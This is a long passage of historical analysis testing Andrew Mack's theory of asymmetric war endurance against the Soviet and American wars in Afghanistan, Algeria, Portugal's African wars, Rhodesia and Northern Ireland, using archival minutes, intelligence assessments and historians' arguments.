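Kalinovsky (2009) argues in *A Long Goodbye* that the Politburo, the small committee of party leaders that ruled the Soviet Union, was looking for a way out of Afghanistan soon after the invasion. Soviet leaders stayed because they feared that failure would damage Moscow's reputation as leader of the communist world and defender of the Third World. They also still believed that they could build up the Afghan army and make the government in Kabul more acceptable to its people.

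Minutes from early 1983, published in the Bukovsky Archive's *Withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2016), record both the doubts and the reasons for staying. Gromyko reported that the Afghan government did not control about a third of the country's districts, but thought it too early to agree on a timetable for withdrawal. Yuri Andropov, the general secretary, replied that the real opponent was American imperialism, and "that is why we cannot back off". He also asked for patience, pointing out that the Red Army had fought the basmachi, Muslim rebels in Soviet Central Asia, until the mid-1930s.

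Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985 and told Karmal within days that Soviet troops could not stay forever. Savranskaya and Blanton (2009), in *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989*, date the decision in principle to withdraw to 17 October 1985, when Gorbachev read the Politburo letters from citizens unhappy with the war. But Gorbachev had given the generals a year to settle the problem by force, according to *No Miracles* (2018), a review of a book by Michael Fenzel, and the fighting intensified.

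It hadn't worked by 13 November 1986, when the Politburo met again. The minutes, translated in the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting Minutes* (1986), record Gorbachev warning that without a new approach the war could last another 20 or 30 years. He wanted half the troops out in 1987 and the other half in 1988. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said Soviet soldiers had at some point occupied every piece of land in Afghanistan, yet rebels held most of it. The army could capture any place it chose, but no working government took over afterward. "We have lost the battle for the Afghan people," he said, adding that the army could keep things as they were, but the war would then go on for a long time.

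Chernyaev, one of Gorbachev's aides, took private notes of the same meeting. The notes, in *Politburo on Afghanistan* (Chernyaev, 1986), are blunter than the minutes. In them, Gorbachev says the leadership got itself into this mess by miscalculating and has to get out of it.

Leaving still took more than two years. Moscow had replaced Karmal with Mohammad Najibullah, a former head of the secret police, and wanted him to win over some of his enemies first. It also wanted Pakistan and the United States to stop arming the mujahideen. Gorbachev announced the withdrawal in February 1988. In April, Afghanistan and Pakistan signed the Geneva Accords, which the United Nations had been brokering since 1982, and promised not to interfere in each other's affairs. The two superpowers signed as guarantors, though each went on arming its own side. Soviet troops started leaving in May, and the last crossed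 the border on 15 February 1989.

Gorbachev later blamed the delay on the hope of leaving a stable government behind and the fear that a retreat would look humiliating. He also had to explain the deaths the war had already caused. Radchenko and colleagues quote him telling the Politburo that they could leave quickly and blame their predecessors, but that people would ask, "So why did those people die?"

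### What had changed by 1986

Neither spending nor casualties explains the Soviet decision to leave well. The war was becoming more expensive, but it remained a small part of Soviet military spending. According to official figures released later, Soviet deaths peaked at about 2,300 in 1984 and had fallen to about 1,300 by 1986. Kalinovsky's book describes the war as expensive but sustainable. The historian James Graham Wilson objected in a review that this fits poorly with the evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to leave early. Kalinovsky replied that a war can be sustainable without being desirable. That seems right, and it means an occupier can give up well before it reaches the limit of what it can bear.

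An occupier's effort is a poor guide to its resolve, because a government may be making one last attempt before it quits. The CIA overlooked this possibility. In February 1987, three months after the Politburo had set its two-year limit, the agency judged that the war was unlikely to harm the Soviet Union more than an apparent defeat would. It took the rise in spending as a sign that Moscow would bear "whatever burden is necessary". At the end of that year Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director, bet a diplomat that Gorbachev would announce no withdrawal before President Reagan left office, and he lost the bet within six weeks.

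The new leader mattered more than the costs did. Historians disagree about how free Gorbachev was. According to Kalinovsky's survey of their work, Sarah Mendelson argues that Gorbachev wanted to withdraw from the start but first had to outmanoeuvre conservatives, while Vladislav Zubok thinks he resisted calls to leave from both liberals and conservatives. The archives seem to favour Zubok. The generals had long thought the war unwinnable. Gromyko, who had opposed a timetable in 1983, supported one in 1986 and said that stopping the war was now the most important thing. He must have been responding to more than the change of leader.

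The biggest change was in how much the Soviet leaders thought they would lose by leaving. Andropov had seen Afghanistan as a front in the struggle with the United States. By November 1986 Gorbachev and Akhromeyev agreed that the Americans would not send troops if the Soviets left. Gorbachev told the meeting that "it is not like we want socialism there", and a neutral neighbour would be enough. South Vietnam had lost value to Washington in a similar way. The Soviet leaders had also learned that another year of fighting would probably gain them nothing. In terms of the v/c model, the value and the chance of winning had both fallen, while the annual cost had changed much less.

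Mack expected the pressure in a closed regime to come from insiders, and in Moscow it largely did. Ordinary people also had some influence. Chernyaev's diary for April 1985 mentions a torrent of letters about the war to the Central Committee and the newspaper *Pravda*. But the leaders could decide when to listen. They told party members the casualty figures only after announcing the withdrawal, and the army expelled a colonel who tried to publish his criticisms in a magazine.

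The Soviet withdrawal fits less well with Mack's prediction that closed regimes hold out longer. The Soviet Union had censorship, a border with Afghanistan and a friendly government to protect there, yet it left after losing a much smaller share of its population than the United States had lost in Vietnam. Censorship may also protect a leader who wants to leave, and Gorbachev had no hawkish opposition party that could campaign against him for losing Afghanistan.

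### Whether the Stinger missiles mattered

In 1986 the United States began supplying the mujahideen with Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles that home in on an aircraft's heat. They first shot down Soviet helicopters with them that September. Many Americans came to believe that the Stinger drove the Soviet Union out. Historians are less sure. Ostermann's *New Evidence on the War in Afghanistan* lists the missile's role among the questions for a large 2002 conference on the war.

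There is a serious case that the Stinger missile helped push the Soviets out. Helicopters were among the army's most useful weapons in a mountainous country with few roads, and they were expensive to lose. The CIA estimated that aircraft made up more than 80 per cent of the value of the equipment Moscow had to replace. Pilots who feared Stingers flew higher, where they were less help to soldiers on the ground. Gorbachev set the two-year limit only seven weeks after the first Stinger hits.

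Sceptics point out that the Politburo had agreed to leave in October 1985, before the mujahideen had any Stingers. Neither the minutes of the November 1986 meeting nor Chernyaev's notes mention the missiles. Akhromeyev complained about a border that nobody could close and a government that peasants would not support, and Stingers had caused neither problem. The Soviets were also losing many aircraft before the Stingers arrived. The CIA thought they might have lost more than 300 in 1984 and 1985, nearly nine in ten of them helicopters. It also thought that losses had fallen in 1986 even though air operations had increased, but this is limited evidence about the Stingers, because the CIA's information stopped at the end of October 1986, when the missiles had been in use for about a month.

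The sceptics have the better case on the decision to withdraw. After that decision, the Stingers could still have made the war harder to fight in 1987 and discouraged Soviet leaders from changing their minds.

American aid as a whole mattered more than any one weapon, but it gave the Soviets reasons both to leave and to stay. Wilson thinks that American sanctions and support for the mujahideen prompted the Soviet search for a way out. Kalinovsky partly agrees, though he notes that Soviet leaders were prepared for trouble with Washington when they considered invading. But because of American involvement, leaving would also look like losing to the United States. Gromyko told the Politburo that a long war suited the Americans, and Gorbachev agreed. Outside aid can make an occupation harder to sustain while making the occupier more reluctant to give in.

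### Why Najibullah outlived the withdrawal

Soviet leaders were no longer willing to lose soldiers for Kabul, but they were still willing to spend money on it. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov had recommended this after seven years of war. According to Politburo discussion notes held by the Wilson Center, he said it was better to pay "with money and kerosene, not with men", and suggested a well-paid Afghan army because, in his view, Afghans did not believe in slogans.

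In January 1989, with the last troops about to leave, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov wanted to keep some forces behind to protect Najibullah. The military argued for a complete withdrawal, and Gorbachev sided with it. According to the decision in the Bukovsky Archive's *Leave Afghanistan* (2016), the Politburo agreed instead to help the Afghans guard the highway from the Soviet border to Kabul themselves, even if that meant supplying their units with food. A defence ministry letter of March 1990, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Military assistance* (2017), refers to proposals to send Afghanistan about 1.8 billion roubles' worth of equipment that year. By comparison, the CIA estimated that the entire Soviet war effort cost only about 3 billion roubles in 1986.

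Many people in Washington expected Najibullah to fall within months. In March 1989 the mujahideen tried to take the eastern city of Jalalabad in open battle, which exposed them to his artillery and aircraft, and they failed badly. Najibullah also dropped most of his party's communist language and paid militias to fight for him. The withdrawal probably helped him too, because with no foreign army left to unite them, the mujahideen groups fought each other more and found it harder to present the war as resistance to an invader.

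Najibullah's government fell because Soviet supplies ended. In September 1991 Moscow and Washington agreed to stop arming their sides from the start of 1992, and the Soviet Union, which had been funding the government, dissolved that December. When Najibullah ran out of fuel for his aircraft and money for his militias, Abdul Rashid Dostum, the most important militia commander in the north, changed sides. The government fell in April 1992.

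The mujahideen had therefore outlasted Moscow's willingness to lose soldiers, but Moscow kept paying its Afghan allies until the Soviet state ran out of money and broke up. Radchenko and colleagues report Kalinovsky's view that the Afghan war probably played little part in the Soviet collapse. If so, the resistance took Kabul largely because its enemy collapsed for other reasons. A ruler that can protect its interests through local allies, at a price it hardly notices, is much harder to outlast than one that has to send its own people.

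### The American war

The United States went to war in Afghanistan with more at stake than it had in Vietnam. On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda, an Islamist group based in Afghanistan, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The Taliban, who ruled most of the country, refused to hand over the group's leader, Osama bin Laden. American air power and Afghan militias overthrew the Taliban within about two months, but the movement recovered and began an insurgency against the new government and the foreign troops protecting it.

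The main official review of the war is unfinished. Congress created the Afghanistan War Commission in 2021, and its final report is now due in August 2027. By July 2026 the commission had carried out 381 interviews with 307 people (Afghanistan War Commission, 2026), but it has published no findings. Its *Second Interim Report* (2025) sets out themes and questions that the commissioners call provisional. In April 2026 the Pentagon was still preparing the conclusions of its own review of the withdrawal (KabulNow, 2026).

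American losses rose slowly and then fell steeply. About 100 American service members died in 2005 and about 500 in 2010, after President Barack Obama had sent tens of thousands of extra troops. From 2015, when Afghan forces had taken over most of the fighting, fewer than 30 died each year. Spending fell less, from around 100 billion dollars a year at the peak to about 45 billion in 2018. In all, 2,450 American service members died and 20,760 were wounded, according to the Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was 'a white collar criminal enterprise'*, which also gives 66,000 deaths among Afghan troops. The United States also spent 144.7 billion dollars on reconstruction, according to the government's inspector general. *US Watchdog Rips Failed Nation-Building Effort in Afghanistan in Its Final Report* (2025) compares that figure unfavourably with the Marshall Plan.

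In February 2020 President Donald Trump's administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, the capital of Qatar. The United States promised to remove all its troops within 14 months. In return, the Taliban promised to stop groups such as al-Qaeda from using Afghanistan to threaten Americans. The Afghan government was not a party to the agreement. In April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that the United States would leave. No American died in combat in Afghanistan between the signing and August 2021, when a suicide bomber killed 13 Americans during the evacuation of Kabul.

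### Why the United States left a war that had become cheap

Mack's mechanism, in which rising losses create a growing opposition at home, does not explain this decision well. Stoker, in *Why America Loses Wars*, points out that the army had suffered no stunning setbacks, that there were no mass protests and that most Americans hardly seemed to notice the war. Biden decided that the war was no longer in the national interest.

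American deaths may have been low by 2021 only because the United States had promised to leave. The Taliban had stopped attacking Americans in return for a departure date, and Biden argued that they would start again if the troops stayed. Only about 2,500 American troops were left by then, so staying might have meant sending more. This is a good argument about 2021, but it does not explain why American deaths were also very low in the five years before the Doha agreement. They were low then because Afghan soldiers were dying instead. About 27 Afghan soldiers died in the war for every American.

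The better explanation is that the war had lost most of its value. The Afghanistan War Commission describes its overarching purpose as preventing another attack on the United States. Within ten years, American forces had badly weakened al-Qaeda, and in 2011 they killed bin Laden in Pakistan. The Biden administration maintained that it could deal with any remaining danger using aircraft and intelligence based elsewhere. The commission asks why, if that was true, the United States and its allies had invested so much in building an Afghan state. In the v/c model, v should be the value of staying compared with the next best option. Once leaders believe that drones can deal with the danger, v is only the extra safety that troops provide.

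The commission describes an "exit paradox" in which four administrations wanted a quick resolution but ran an open-ended mission, with no agreement on how much progress would be enough. Stoker blames such vagueness for American defeats in general, because a government that hasn't decided what winning means can't work out how to win. A clearer aim might have helped the United States fight the war better, and might also have led it to leave earlier, since it had largely achieved its narrowest aim by 2011.

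Low casualties don't repair public support either. Mueller's equation for Vietnam uses total casualties, which can only go up. For the 23,210 Americans killed and wounded in Afghanistan, it predicts 53 per cent support. Gallup found in the summer of 2021 that Americans were split almost evenly over whether the war had been a mistake. The close match is probably luck, since Mueller fitted the equation to a different war and generation, but the equation is still useful for understanding the effect of a quiet year. With casualties already that high, another hundred would lower support by only about 0.03 of a percentage point, but the support already lost would not return.

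Few people were paying attention to the war in Afghanistan, so it had few opponents and few defenders. Trump and Biden had both promised to end it, and neither faced much of a movement to keep it going. Political vulnerability, in Mack's sense, was low in 2021, but there was also little political penalty for leaving, at least until the pictures from Kabul airport appeared.

The two withdrawals ended very differently. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, two weeks before the last American soldier left. Myers (2022), in *Afghan government didn't think US would actually leave, report finds*, gives one reason from the inspector general's inquiry into the collapse, which is that Kabul had not prepared for a departure it didn't believe would happen. The commission adds that the Afghan army depended on outside support systems it could not replace alone, and the American contractors who maintained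 its aircraft left along with the troops. Najibullah's officials had also panicked when they learned that the Soviets were leaving, according to Chernyaev's notes, but Moscow gave them more than two years to get used to the idea and then kept sending supplies. Najibullah also had the advantage of divided enemies, since the mujahideen were rivals who distrusted one another, while the Taliban had a single leadership.

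### Endurance under the two political systems

| | Soviet war | American war |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 years | 20 years |
| Most troops at one time | about 120,000 | about 100,000 |
| Occupier's military deaths | almost 15,000 | 2,450 |
| Deaths per year | about 1,600 | about 120 |
| Allied government's survival after the last troops left | 3 years | fell before they left |

Which occupier had more staying power depends on the measure. The Soviet Union lost six times as many soldiers before it left, which fits the idea that closed regimes tolerate more losses, but the United States fits the opposite idea because it stayed more than twice as long. Under the v/c model, an occupier with much lower annual losses should last longer, so we can't infer much about the two political systems from how long each war lasted. The difference in total losses is better evidence for Mack's argument, but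 it is weak, because the Soviet Union had a border to protect and the United States had already lost far more soldiers in Vietnam than either country lost in Afghanistan.

Cassidy (2003), in *Russia in Afghanistan and Chechnya*, attributes Soviet failure in Afghanistan to paradoxes that face any great power in a small war. One is that the weaker side's will is unconditional while the great power's is conditional, so failure to win quickly erodes the great power's cohesion at home. The Afghan wars support the claim about will more than the claim about cohesion. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was close to breaking when its leaders decided to withdraw. Both had concluded that they could live with the likely result, while Afghans did not have the option of withdrawing.

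### Sanctuary and outside aid

In both wars, the guerrillas also had a refuge that their enemy would not enter in force. The mujahideen rested, trained and collected American and Saudi weapons in Pakistan. Gromyko told the Politburo in 1986 that hundreds of mountain passes made the border impossible to seal, and Akhromeyev reported that 50,000 Soviet soldiers were trying and failing to close it. A Soviet diplomat told the same meeting that, by the Afghan government's account, peasants in rebel areas were better supplied with basic goods than those in government areas, because smugglers brought the goods in from Pakistan.

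Twenty years later Pakistan was officially America's partner. It helped hunt al-Qaeda and let supplies for American troops pass through its territory, but it was unwilling to deny the Taliban a refuge. In the commission's view, this "enabled the insurgency in meaningful ways". The United States could not press Pakistan too hard because it needed those supply routes.

Sanctuary helps a resistance meet both of Mack's conditions. Fighters who can withdraw across a border are hard to defeat and can choose when to return and inflict losses. In the v/c model, sanctuary lowers their annual cost, so they can last longer with the same level of resolve. The amount of outside aid seems to have mattered less than the refuge. The mujahideen had a superpower's backing and weapons that the Central Committee valued at billions of dollars. The Taliban had no comparable support and relied on help from inside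 Pakistan and money from taxes and the opium trade, yet they outlasted a richer opponent.

This makes it hard to credit Afghan resolve alone. The North Vietnamese had foreign suppliers and refuges in neighbouring countries too, so all three resistance movements had help that a determined people might lack. Andropov's basmachi also fought a foreign army in difficult country, and they used northern Afghanistan as a refuge until the Afghan government drove them out in the early 1930s. The Red Army defeated the last of them within a few years.

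## Wars with settlers at stake in Algeria, Portuguese Africa, Rhodesia and Northern Ireland

France and Portugal had settlers in the African territories they fought over, whereas neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had a large community of its own people in Afghanistan. Mack predicted that settlers would delay a withdrawal, and that they would be harder to beat than the home country if they broke away from it. There is good evidence for the delay, but much less evidence that settlers hold out longer on their own.

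### Algeria, a colony that was legally part of France

France invaded Algeria in 1830 and from 1848 governed the north as French departments. By 1959 about 1,025,000 settlers lived there, a tenth of the population. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on 1 November 1954. A few days later François Mitterrand, the interior minister, rejected talks with the rebels. Mack quotes him as saying that in the Algerian departments "the only negotiation is war".

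France's declared interest in Algeria was about as strong as a country's interest can be when it isn't threatened with invasion. Most politicians in Paris called Algeria French soil. Prospectors found oil in the Sahara in 1956, and France tested its first nuclear weapon there in 1960. The army had just lost Indochina, and many officers were determined not to lose again. Connelly (2002) describes in *A Diplomatic Revolution* how French officials hired Madison Avenue public relations firms and took members of Congress on trips to Algeria to win American support.

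France matched its words with a large commitment, eventually keeping about 400,000 troops in Algeria. That was roughly 0.9 per cent of the French population, more than three times the share of Americans deployed in Vietnam at the peak. France also sent conscripts, which it had not done in Indochina. Mack's argument predicts this greater effort from an occupier with more at stake, but conscription also brought the war to ordinary French families.

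Early repression helped the FLN by turning Muslims against France, which the militants had failed to do by themselves. France then offered political concessions, but by then the FLN was demanding more. Mack thinks concessions in such wars tend to be too small and too late.

In January 1957 the French government gave General Jacques Massu's paratroopers police powers in Algiers, where the FLN was bombing cafés. The paratroopers destroyed the FLN's network in the city within the year, using mass arrests and widespread torture. France also built electrified fences along the Tunisian and Moroccan borders, which cut off thousands of FLN fighters from the war. The Soviets never managed anything similar on Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. The FLN did not regain the military initiative, so France had largely suppressed the guerrillas and cut them off from their sanctuary several years before it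 left.

The torture in Algiers helped create opposition to the war in France, but Mack thought the main cause was the war's toll on the French themselves, since most of them had no more sympathy for the FLN than most Americans had for the Viet Cong. The two causes are hard to separate, because the conscripts who came home had also seen how the army fought. According to the magazine Dissent, the war killed some 17,000 French soldiers, about 3,500 French civilians and between 250,000 and 578,000 Algerians, most of them non-combatants. French military deaths were about 0.04 per cent of the population, compared with about 0.03 per cent for the United States in Vietnam once deaths outside combat are included. Relative to its population, France accepted only somewhat higher losses for a territory with a million settlers.

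### How the settlers' resistance turned France against them

The settlers delayed France's withdrawal from Algeria for years. In May 1958, fearing that a new government in Paris would negotiate, settlers seized government buildings in Algiers, and the army's commanders there sided with them. The crisis brought down the Fourth Republic and returned Charles de Gaulle to power. The settlers expected him to keep Algeria French, but in September 1959 he offered Algerians a vote on their future, and in January 1961 three-quarters of voters approved the policy in a referendum.

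In April 1961 four retired generals, including Maurice Challe, a former commander in Algeria, seized Algiers to stop de Gaulle. He broadcast an appeal to the troops, which conscripts heard on their transistor radios. Most of the army refused to join the revolt, and it collapsed within days. Some officers and settlers fought on through the Secret Army Organisation (OAS), which bombed and assassinated its opponents in Algeria and France.

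France and the FLN agreed a ceasefire in March 1962. A week later French soldiers fired on settlers demonstrating in Algiers and killed at least 50 of them. In April, 91 per cent of voters in France approved the agreement, in a referendum that excluded residents of Algeria. On 1 July Algerians voted for independence by 99.7 per cent. Most of the settlers left within months. By then the French army, which had gone to war to protect the settlers, was hunting down the OAS, the last group still fighting for them.

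France left Algeria despite having declared a high interest in staying. One reason is that the settlers stood to lose their homes and their position, while voters in mainland France did not. De Gaulle also thought the war was holding back his plans for a modern, nuclear-armed France with a leading role in Europe. The settlers' resistance slowed the withdrawal at first, but later became a reason for it. After settlers and officers had brought down one republic and tried to overthrow another, keeping Algeria looked more dangerous to French democracy than losing it.

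Mack writes that leaders in such conflicts concede because they have no choice. That seems too strong for de Gaulle, who had the upper hand militarily and a growing economy behind him. France could have held Algeria for years longer, but it had lost the will to rule there.

### Portugal's officers end its wars

Portugal was much poorer than France but held on longer. It fought independence movements in Angola from 1961, in Guinea-Bissau from 1963 and in Mozambique from 1964. Mack doubted that Portugal stayed only out of an irrational attachment to empire. British and French companies could keep trading with former colonies, but Portuguese companies were too weak to compete without political control. Foreign capital already dominated the most important businesses in the Portuguese colonies. Portugal would therefore lose most of the economic benefits if it left, including future income from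 Angola's oil and minerals.

By the mid-1970s the wars were taking almost half of the Portuguese government's budget, according to *Apartheid South Africa and the Collapse of the Portuguese Empire* (Miller, 2016). Portugal also depended on its NATO allies for weapons, and many young men emigrated instead of serving. The dictatorship censored the news and banned opposition, so an anti-war movement like the American one could not form. On 25 April 1974 a group of mostly junior officers overthrew the dictatorship in a day. The new government promptly agreed to dismantle the empire, and all three territories were independent by the end of 1975.

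Portugal is the best evidence so far for Mack's prediction about closed regimes. It fought for thirteen years, nearly twice as long as France fought in Algeria, and the pressure eventually came from insiders. They were captains and majors who had done several tours in Africa and saw no end to them, rather than the modernisers Mack had in mind. An army sees the war it is fighting even when the government censors newspapers to hide it from the public.

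Contrary to Mack's expectations, the more than half a million settlers in Angola and Mozambique never set up a state of their own. In a note added to the paper, Mack reports that the threat of a breakaway in Mozambique "evaporated" as whites left for Portugal and South Africa. Most of Angola's settlers left in 1975.

Settlers evidently need more than a threat to their survival to break away from the home country. Those in Algeria, Angola and Mozambique had relied on armies that took their orders from Europe. When those armies stopped protecting them, they had no state of their own to fall back on.

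### Rhodesia's settlers rule alone

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was different because Britain had let its settlers govern themselves since 1923, with their own parliament, civil service and armed forces. Britain refused to grant independence until the white government began to transfer power to the black majority, so Ian Smith's government declared independence on 11 November 1965. Britain responded with trade sanctions, including an oil embargo, but ruled out using force, so the settlers could break away without fighting anyone.

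Time magazine reported in 1976 that Rhodesia had 274,000 white people and 6.1 million black people, a ratio of 1 to 22. White Rhodesians had no other country where they could rule.

For several years Rhodesia's settlers were as hard to beat as Mack had predicted. The two nationalist movements, ZAPU and ZANU, sent armed groups across the border from Zambia between 1965 and 1969. *Lessons for Contemporary Counterinsurgencies* (Hoffman, Taw and Arnold, 1991) calls the campaign "a complete failure". The police had agents inside both movements, and local people were often too frightened or indifferent to help. Chinese advisers then retrained ZANU's fighters, teaching them to win over villagers before fighting. In 1971 ZANU allied with FRELIMO, the movement fighting the Portuguese in Mozambique. Its guerrillas operated in north-eastern Rhodesia for almost a year before the authorities noticed.

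The Portuguese coup transformed the war. Once FRELIMO governed Mozambique, ZANU's fighters could cross the entire eastern border, and recruits arrived in large numbers. In a briefing written when nearly 7,000 guerrillas were inside the country, the CIA judged that Rhodesian forces could defeat virtually any group they found, but could not stop others from arriving or from operating across much of the countryside. The agency did not think the guerrillas were close to a military victory.

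Historians still disagree about who was winning the Rhodesian war. The U.S. Department of Defense (2023) describes a professional army that was essentially winning while international isolation defeated its government politically. *The Fall of the Republic* (1988), a University of South Africa thesis, argues that Rhodesia was losing militarily because it had no coherent strategy. There is good evidence for both views, because the army won most of its battles but controlled less of the country each year. It couldn't keep losing territory indefinitely, so the thesis seems closer to the truth.

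### The difference between will and capacity

The simple v/c model assumes that a side can always pay if it wants to. This is reasonable for a metropole, which uses only a fraction of its resources in a small war. It is not reasonable for a settler state. Let R be everything a side can draw on for the war, in the same units as v and c. The side then lasts for

v/c or R/c years, whichever is shorter.

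Suppose that the settlers value winning at 1,000 and the war costs them 100 a year. They would be willing to fight for ten years, but if they can raise only 600, they will have to stop after six. If an ally pays 40 of the annual cost, their share falls to 60 and they can last ten years. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small state's endurance can depend more on its ally's decisions than on its own resolve. Even a ruler whose will never faded would be limited by the resources it could raise.

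Rhodesia was approaching that limit in several ways, most obviously through a shortage of white men, who did most of the compulsory service. In *Other People's Sons*, Luise White traces how the demands on them grew.

| Year | What the government required of white men |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 4½ months of national service |
| 1972 | 9 months for those aged 18 to 25, then call-ups over three years |
| 1976 | 18 months by the end of the year, then repeated call-ups |
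| 1978 | up to 190 days a year for reservists under 38, and ten weeks for men aged 38 to 49 |
| 1979 | guard duty in towns for men aged 50 to 60 |

Every man on patrol was taken away from his job on a farm or in an office or factory. Even so, according to Hoffman and colleagues, government forces only roughly equalled the guerrillas in number. Military planners commonly want ten soldiers for every guerrilla. The government could have recruited more black volunteers, who had long served in the army, but it had to find the money to pay them.

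The war was costing a million dollars a day by December 1978, and defence spending had risen by 610 per cent in six years. Even so, Rhodesia was spending less on the war than the University of California, Berkeley, spent on its annual administration, according to a comparison quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. A large country would hardly have noticed such a sum, but Rhodesia was also facing a recession, sanctions and the loss of taxpayers, all of which appear in the CIA's *Zimbabwe-Rhodesia* (1979), a set of assessments from that August. The same document calls physical damage light but growing, so the guerrillas were exhausting the economy much more than destroying it.

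### Emigration and the limits of a survival stake

Rhodesia's white population fell from just under 300,000 in the mid-1970s to about 240,000 by 1979. Brownell (2008), in *Rhodesia's War of Numbers*, argues that this demographic defeat was directly responsible for the collapse of white rule. On his account, the war added to older problems: high white emigration, a white population that had never been very settled, and rapid African population growth. Brownell is right that the problem began before the worst of the fighting, but it is hard to treat emigration as a separate cause in the late 1970s, when long call-ups and guerrilla attacks gave people strong reasons to leave. ZAPU's army shot down two civilian airliners in 1978 and 1979, killing 107 people.

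Emigration also shows a weakness in the idea of a survival stake. White Rhodesians as a group could not retreat and remain rulers, but individual families could move to South Africa or Britain, and thousands did. Each family that lost the will to stay and left also reduced the capacity of those who remained.

The government was therefore reluctant to coerce its own people, even though a fight for survival might seem to justify it. Officials worried that each extra month of service would drive more young men abroad. Ignoring a call-up notice was not even illegal, according to Luise White, and by 1978 half of the younger reservists were not reporting for duty. In one year the exemption boards excused or deferred more than 2,400 men. The army repeated a saying among young men that they didn't mind dying for Rhodesia, "but not for the RF" (the Rhodesian Front, Smith's party).

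So white Rhodesians' will to fight was failing too, though unevenly. Many parents still insisted that their sons serve. The writer Peter Godwin's father told him he would be holding the line while politicians negotiated, which was a reason to fight for a better settlement rather than to the end for white rule.

### South African support and South African pressure

South Africa sustained Rhodesia and also did more than any other country to make it accept a settlement. South African police served there from 1967 to 1975. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *The State outside South Africa between 1960 and 1990*, Pretoria paid half of Rhodesia's defence budget in 1975–76. By 1978 it was supplying jets and helicopters and secretly sending troops, some in Rhodesian uniform.

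South Africa wanted stability on its border, however, and did not need Ian Smith in particular. John Vorster, the South African prime minister, saw no hope of a Rhodesian victory after Portugal's withdrawal, according to South African History Online's *13 August 1976*. He also wanted American goodwill after the Soweto uprising of June 1976. *History lesson* (Miller, 2016) describes what followed. In September Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, offered Smith a plan for majority rule within two years, with a fund to compensate whites who sold their homes or farms. Vorster warned Smith that South Africa would end its economic and military support. South Africa closed the border while Smith was in Pretoria, leaving Rhodesia with less than 20 days of oil.

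Smith had said in March that majority rule would not come in a thousand years. He accepted it in principle six months later. The talks that followed failed, and South African help resumed, but Rhodesia's leaders now knew they could not fight without it.

In March 1978 Smith made a deal with black leaders who had no guerrilla armies. White voters approved the new constitution in January 1979, with 85 per cent in favour on a 71 per cent turnout, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Bishop Abel Muzorewa became prime minister, but whites kept control of the army and much of the government. The guerrillas fought on, and no major country recognised the new state. That autumn Britain brought all the parties to Lancaster House in London.

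The clearest evidence of why the whites settled comes from the minutes of a secret meeting in Pretoria on 20 October 1979, published as the Wilson Center's *Meeting between South African Prime Minister Botha and a Zimbabwe/Rhodesian Delegation* (1979). David Smith, the Rhodesian finance minister, said that South Africa had promised 200 million of the 300 million dollars his government had requested, and that the shortfall could become critical within a month. If Muzorewa came home from London with nothing, "massive white emigration" would follow, and any later constitution would be worse. General Peter Walls, who commanded the armed forces, saw no viable alternative to a settlement "because of the economic situation and white uncertainties".

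The Rhodesians were asking for money, so they had reason to make their need sound urgent. But David Smith also said that the economy was still strong and that his government would have to go on fighting with or without South African support. Rhodesia had not yet run out of men or money, but its leaders could see that it might and wanted to negotiate before it did. Game theorists would expect a losing side to behave this way.

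The delegation had not accepted defeat either. Its members believed that Britain wanted Muzorewa in charge, and David Smith had no doubt that Muzorewa could win an early election with South African help. With sanctions gone, they could buy equipment elsewhere and keep fighting the guerrillas if necessary. The guerrillas' hosts, Mozambique and Zambia, were also pressing for peace because Rhodesian raids were doing them serious damage. The parties signed an agreement in December 1979 that protected property and reserved 20 of the 100 seats in parliament for whites. White leaders had badly misjudged the election that followed, which ZANU's leader, Robert Mugabe, won easily.

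Rhodesia survived sanctions for fourteen years, so they clearly weren't enough on their own. They had more effect after Mozambique closed its ports to Rhodesian trade in 1976, which left South Africa as the only reliable route. The war also mattered more once Portugal had left Mozambique, because Rhodesia then had a long new border to defend.

The serious fighting in Rhodesia lasted from 1972 to 1979, about as long as the war in Algeria and a little over half as long as Portugal's wars. Rhodesia's settlers had far more at stake than France or Portugal, and fewer scruples about using force than a French government facing its voters, but they did not last longer. Mack was right that the settlers would be hard to dislodge, but he overlooked how much less they had to fight with than a metropole did.

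### Mack's forecasts and Northern Ireland

Mack writes in his conclusion that for both Portugal and Britain the question was no longer whether to withdraw "but rather when and how". He was right about Portugal, but the forecast deserves only modest credit because he finished the main text before the coup and added this passage afterward, when the government that was determined to stay had already fallen. His forecast that Britain would withdraw from Northern Ireland was bolder but wrong.

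Many people would reject the comparison, because Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom and most of its people wanted it to be. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, do not see Britain as an occupier or themselves as settlers, since many of their families arrived in the seventeenth century. Irish republicans called the British presence an occupation, and the Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought to end it. The case is still a useful test of Mack's theory, because he made a clear prediction about it.

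In 1974 Mack had reasons to expect a British withdrawal from Northern Ireland. Troops had been on the streets since 1969, several political initiatives had failed, and campaigns to bring the soldiers home were growing. The IRA remained undefeated and, he thought, could escalate when it needed to. Harold Wilson, the prime minister, did privately consider withdrawal that year. For decades afterwards, polls in Britain often found that more people wanted the troops out than wanted them to stay.

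But Mack's argument requires the occupier's losses to grow, and Britain's did not. More than 100 British soldiers died in 1972, the worst year. Fewer than 50 died in most years after the 1970s, partly because the government gave the local police and locally recruited soldiers a larger role. The IRA and other armed groups killed about 700 soldiers over nearly four decades, or roughly 0.001 per cent of the British population. Voters who wanted Britain to leave rarely cared enough to change their vote over it, and the main parties mostly avoided contesting the issue. The IRA met Mack's first condition by visibly avoiding defeat, but it could not keep British losses high enough to meet the second.

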